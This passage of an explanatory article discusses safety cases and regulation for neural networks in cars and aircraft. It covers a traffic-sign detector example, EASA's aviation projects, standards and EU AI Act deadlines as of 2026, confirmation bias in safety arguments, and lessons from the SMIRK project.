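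Hawkins then replaces these three requirements with one that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the network finds, how many it reports falsely and how well its boxes fit. But a network that finds only 90% of the signs, with no false detections, would score 0.90 and pass, even though it misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows. Hawkins notes that engineers must justify the threshold against all three original requirements, but the example does not include this justification.

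The car is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images in its dataset come from Germany. Removing the signs that Britain doesn't use still leaves the dataset without British signs that Germany lacks. The network must also cope with 1,728 combinations of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. With 43 kinds of sign, there is less than one image on average for each sign in each combination. Some combinations never occur, and Hawkins fills other gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare, so the argument also depends on how realistic these effects are.

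For verification, people who had not developed the network assembled new test images, including difficult combinations such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The evidence about fog came from DeepCert, a tool that combines tests with formal proofs. The chosen network scored above 0.90 at artificial haze levels up to 0.5. This was meant to show that the network recognises stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example includes no measurements of drivers. It also does not convert the 0.5 haze level into visibility in metres, which the car would need to determine when the fog is too thick.

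Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through a process that would normally take many, and suggests that engineers could respond to a poor result by restricting the car to lighter fog. The example ends before the stage where the detector is tested in a complete car.

### Two aviation projects

EASA has worked with companies to find out what evidence it could reasonably require from them. With the Swiss company Daedalean, it studied a network that guides a landing by finding the runway in camera images. A central question was how far results on test images can support a claim about new images from the same operating conditions. The 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper includes this system among its demonstrations, but these are not complete safety cases because, according to the paper, they apply the guidance only partially.

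EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal proofs using a network that estimates how long a bearing will last. Its inputs are physical measurements, like those of the ACAS Xu networks, and these suit a verifier better than images do. Engineers can require, for example, that a small change in the readings doesn't change the estimate much, and that signs of greater wear never lengthen the predicted life. A network can satisfy both rules and still predict the wrong lifetime, so engineers also need test data from real bearings.

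### What the rules require in late 2026

Only some of the rules are final. The aviation dates in the table come from EASA (2026), except for ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing together. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the status of that standard as of 2 October.

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
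| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety in all industries | Published in 2024 as a report, without requirements |
| NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | EASA's proposal of 10 November 2025 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Aviation | Proposed on 3 June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Many uses and products | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

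ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their choice of AI technology, trace their data requirements back to safety requirements, and set a pass mark for every test. They must also provide evidence that the system has no unintended functions, although neither testing nor inspection can fully establish this. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into those for which existing safety standards are enough, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. Its draft successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

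NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported in November 2025 that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Meanwhile, companies can use the concept paper as non-binding guidance. EASA accepted comments on the paper's proposed third issue until 12 August 2026.

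The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

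Most of these duties do not apply directly to products such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 for this purpose. The Act also lets companies keep selling a model of system that is on the market before the duties apply, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For a network, this raises the question of whether retraining counts as a significant change.

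Companies that follow an officially recognised European standard can presume that they meet the legal duties it covers. However, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one such standard by October 2026, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). That standard covers how a company manages quality and does not specify how accurate or robust a network must be.

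These documents mostly require a reasoned argument and set few numerical limits for networks. This is reasonable because the acceptable miss rate for a camera depends on the number of images, the other sensors and the backup. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to grow with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. For example, an AI tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently checks everything it produces. The disadvantage is that developers choose their own pass marks. When a safety case gives two different limits, as SMIRK's does, there is no outside figure for deciding which is right.

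### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

People who write a safety case start with the claim that a system is safe, then look for evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the case missed the main dangers.

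Defenders of safety cases reply that people can be biased under any procedure, including a checklist, and that a written argument at least exposes each step to critics. They recommend giving somebody the job of attacking the argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby build this into their Assurance 2.0 approach, in which authors record in the case itself each reason why a claim might be false, called a defeater, and explain how they dealt with it.

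SMIRK partly supports both sides. Its developers looked for weak groups, found that children met the requirements, and did not report the problem with construction workers. But they published the results for each group, so an outsider can find the problem with a few subtractions. This protection is lost when a company keeps its safety case secret, unless it gives an independent assessor the same data and enough time to look for faults.

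### Reports from practice

SMIRK was a joint project of research institutes and engineering companies, so Borg and colleagues can also report which methods such a team chose. They relied on tests, simulated drives and formal reviews of documents. They did not try to prove properties of the network, because they considered testing much more mature for networks of this kind. They chose the test scenes from a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances. They considered search programs that look for failures a useful addition to systematic coverage, but not a replacement for it.

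In the document reviews, several engineers read the requirements separately and then compared what they had found. The overlap let them estimate how many problems remained. If two reviewers each find 10 problems and 5 of these are the same, the document probably contains about 20, of which they have found 15. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same problems.

Borg and colleagues spent a lot of time agreeing on what counts as an error. If a detector draws a badly fitting box around a real pedestrian, it counts as a false positive under the usual scoring rules, although braking would be correct. Most of the false positives left in the final tests were badly fitting boxes around distant children. Borg and colleagues therefore use the term "ghost braking" for false alarms that affect the car, and recommend teaching everyone involved how these differ from false positives in the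 scoring.

They also found that the companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, and they warn that legal discussions can end such a project. To continue, they removed most details of which company had contributed what, and accepted that this weakened their study. A safety case needs people who take responsibility for its judgements, so this reluctance is a practical obstacle to publishing one.

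Other accounts report similar views, but none shows how common they are among safety engineers. After workshops with experts from the Swedish car industry, *Safely Entering the Deep* recommended monitors around the network and simulated tests of the whole system. In aviation, EASA observed in 2024 that most proposed applications still used machine learning, but high safety standards were pushing some companies towards AI based on explicit rules and knowledge.
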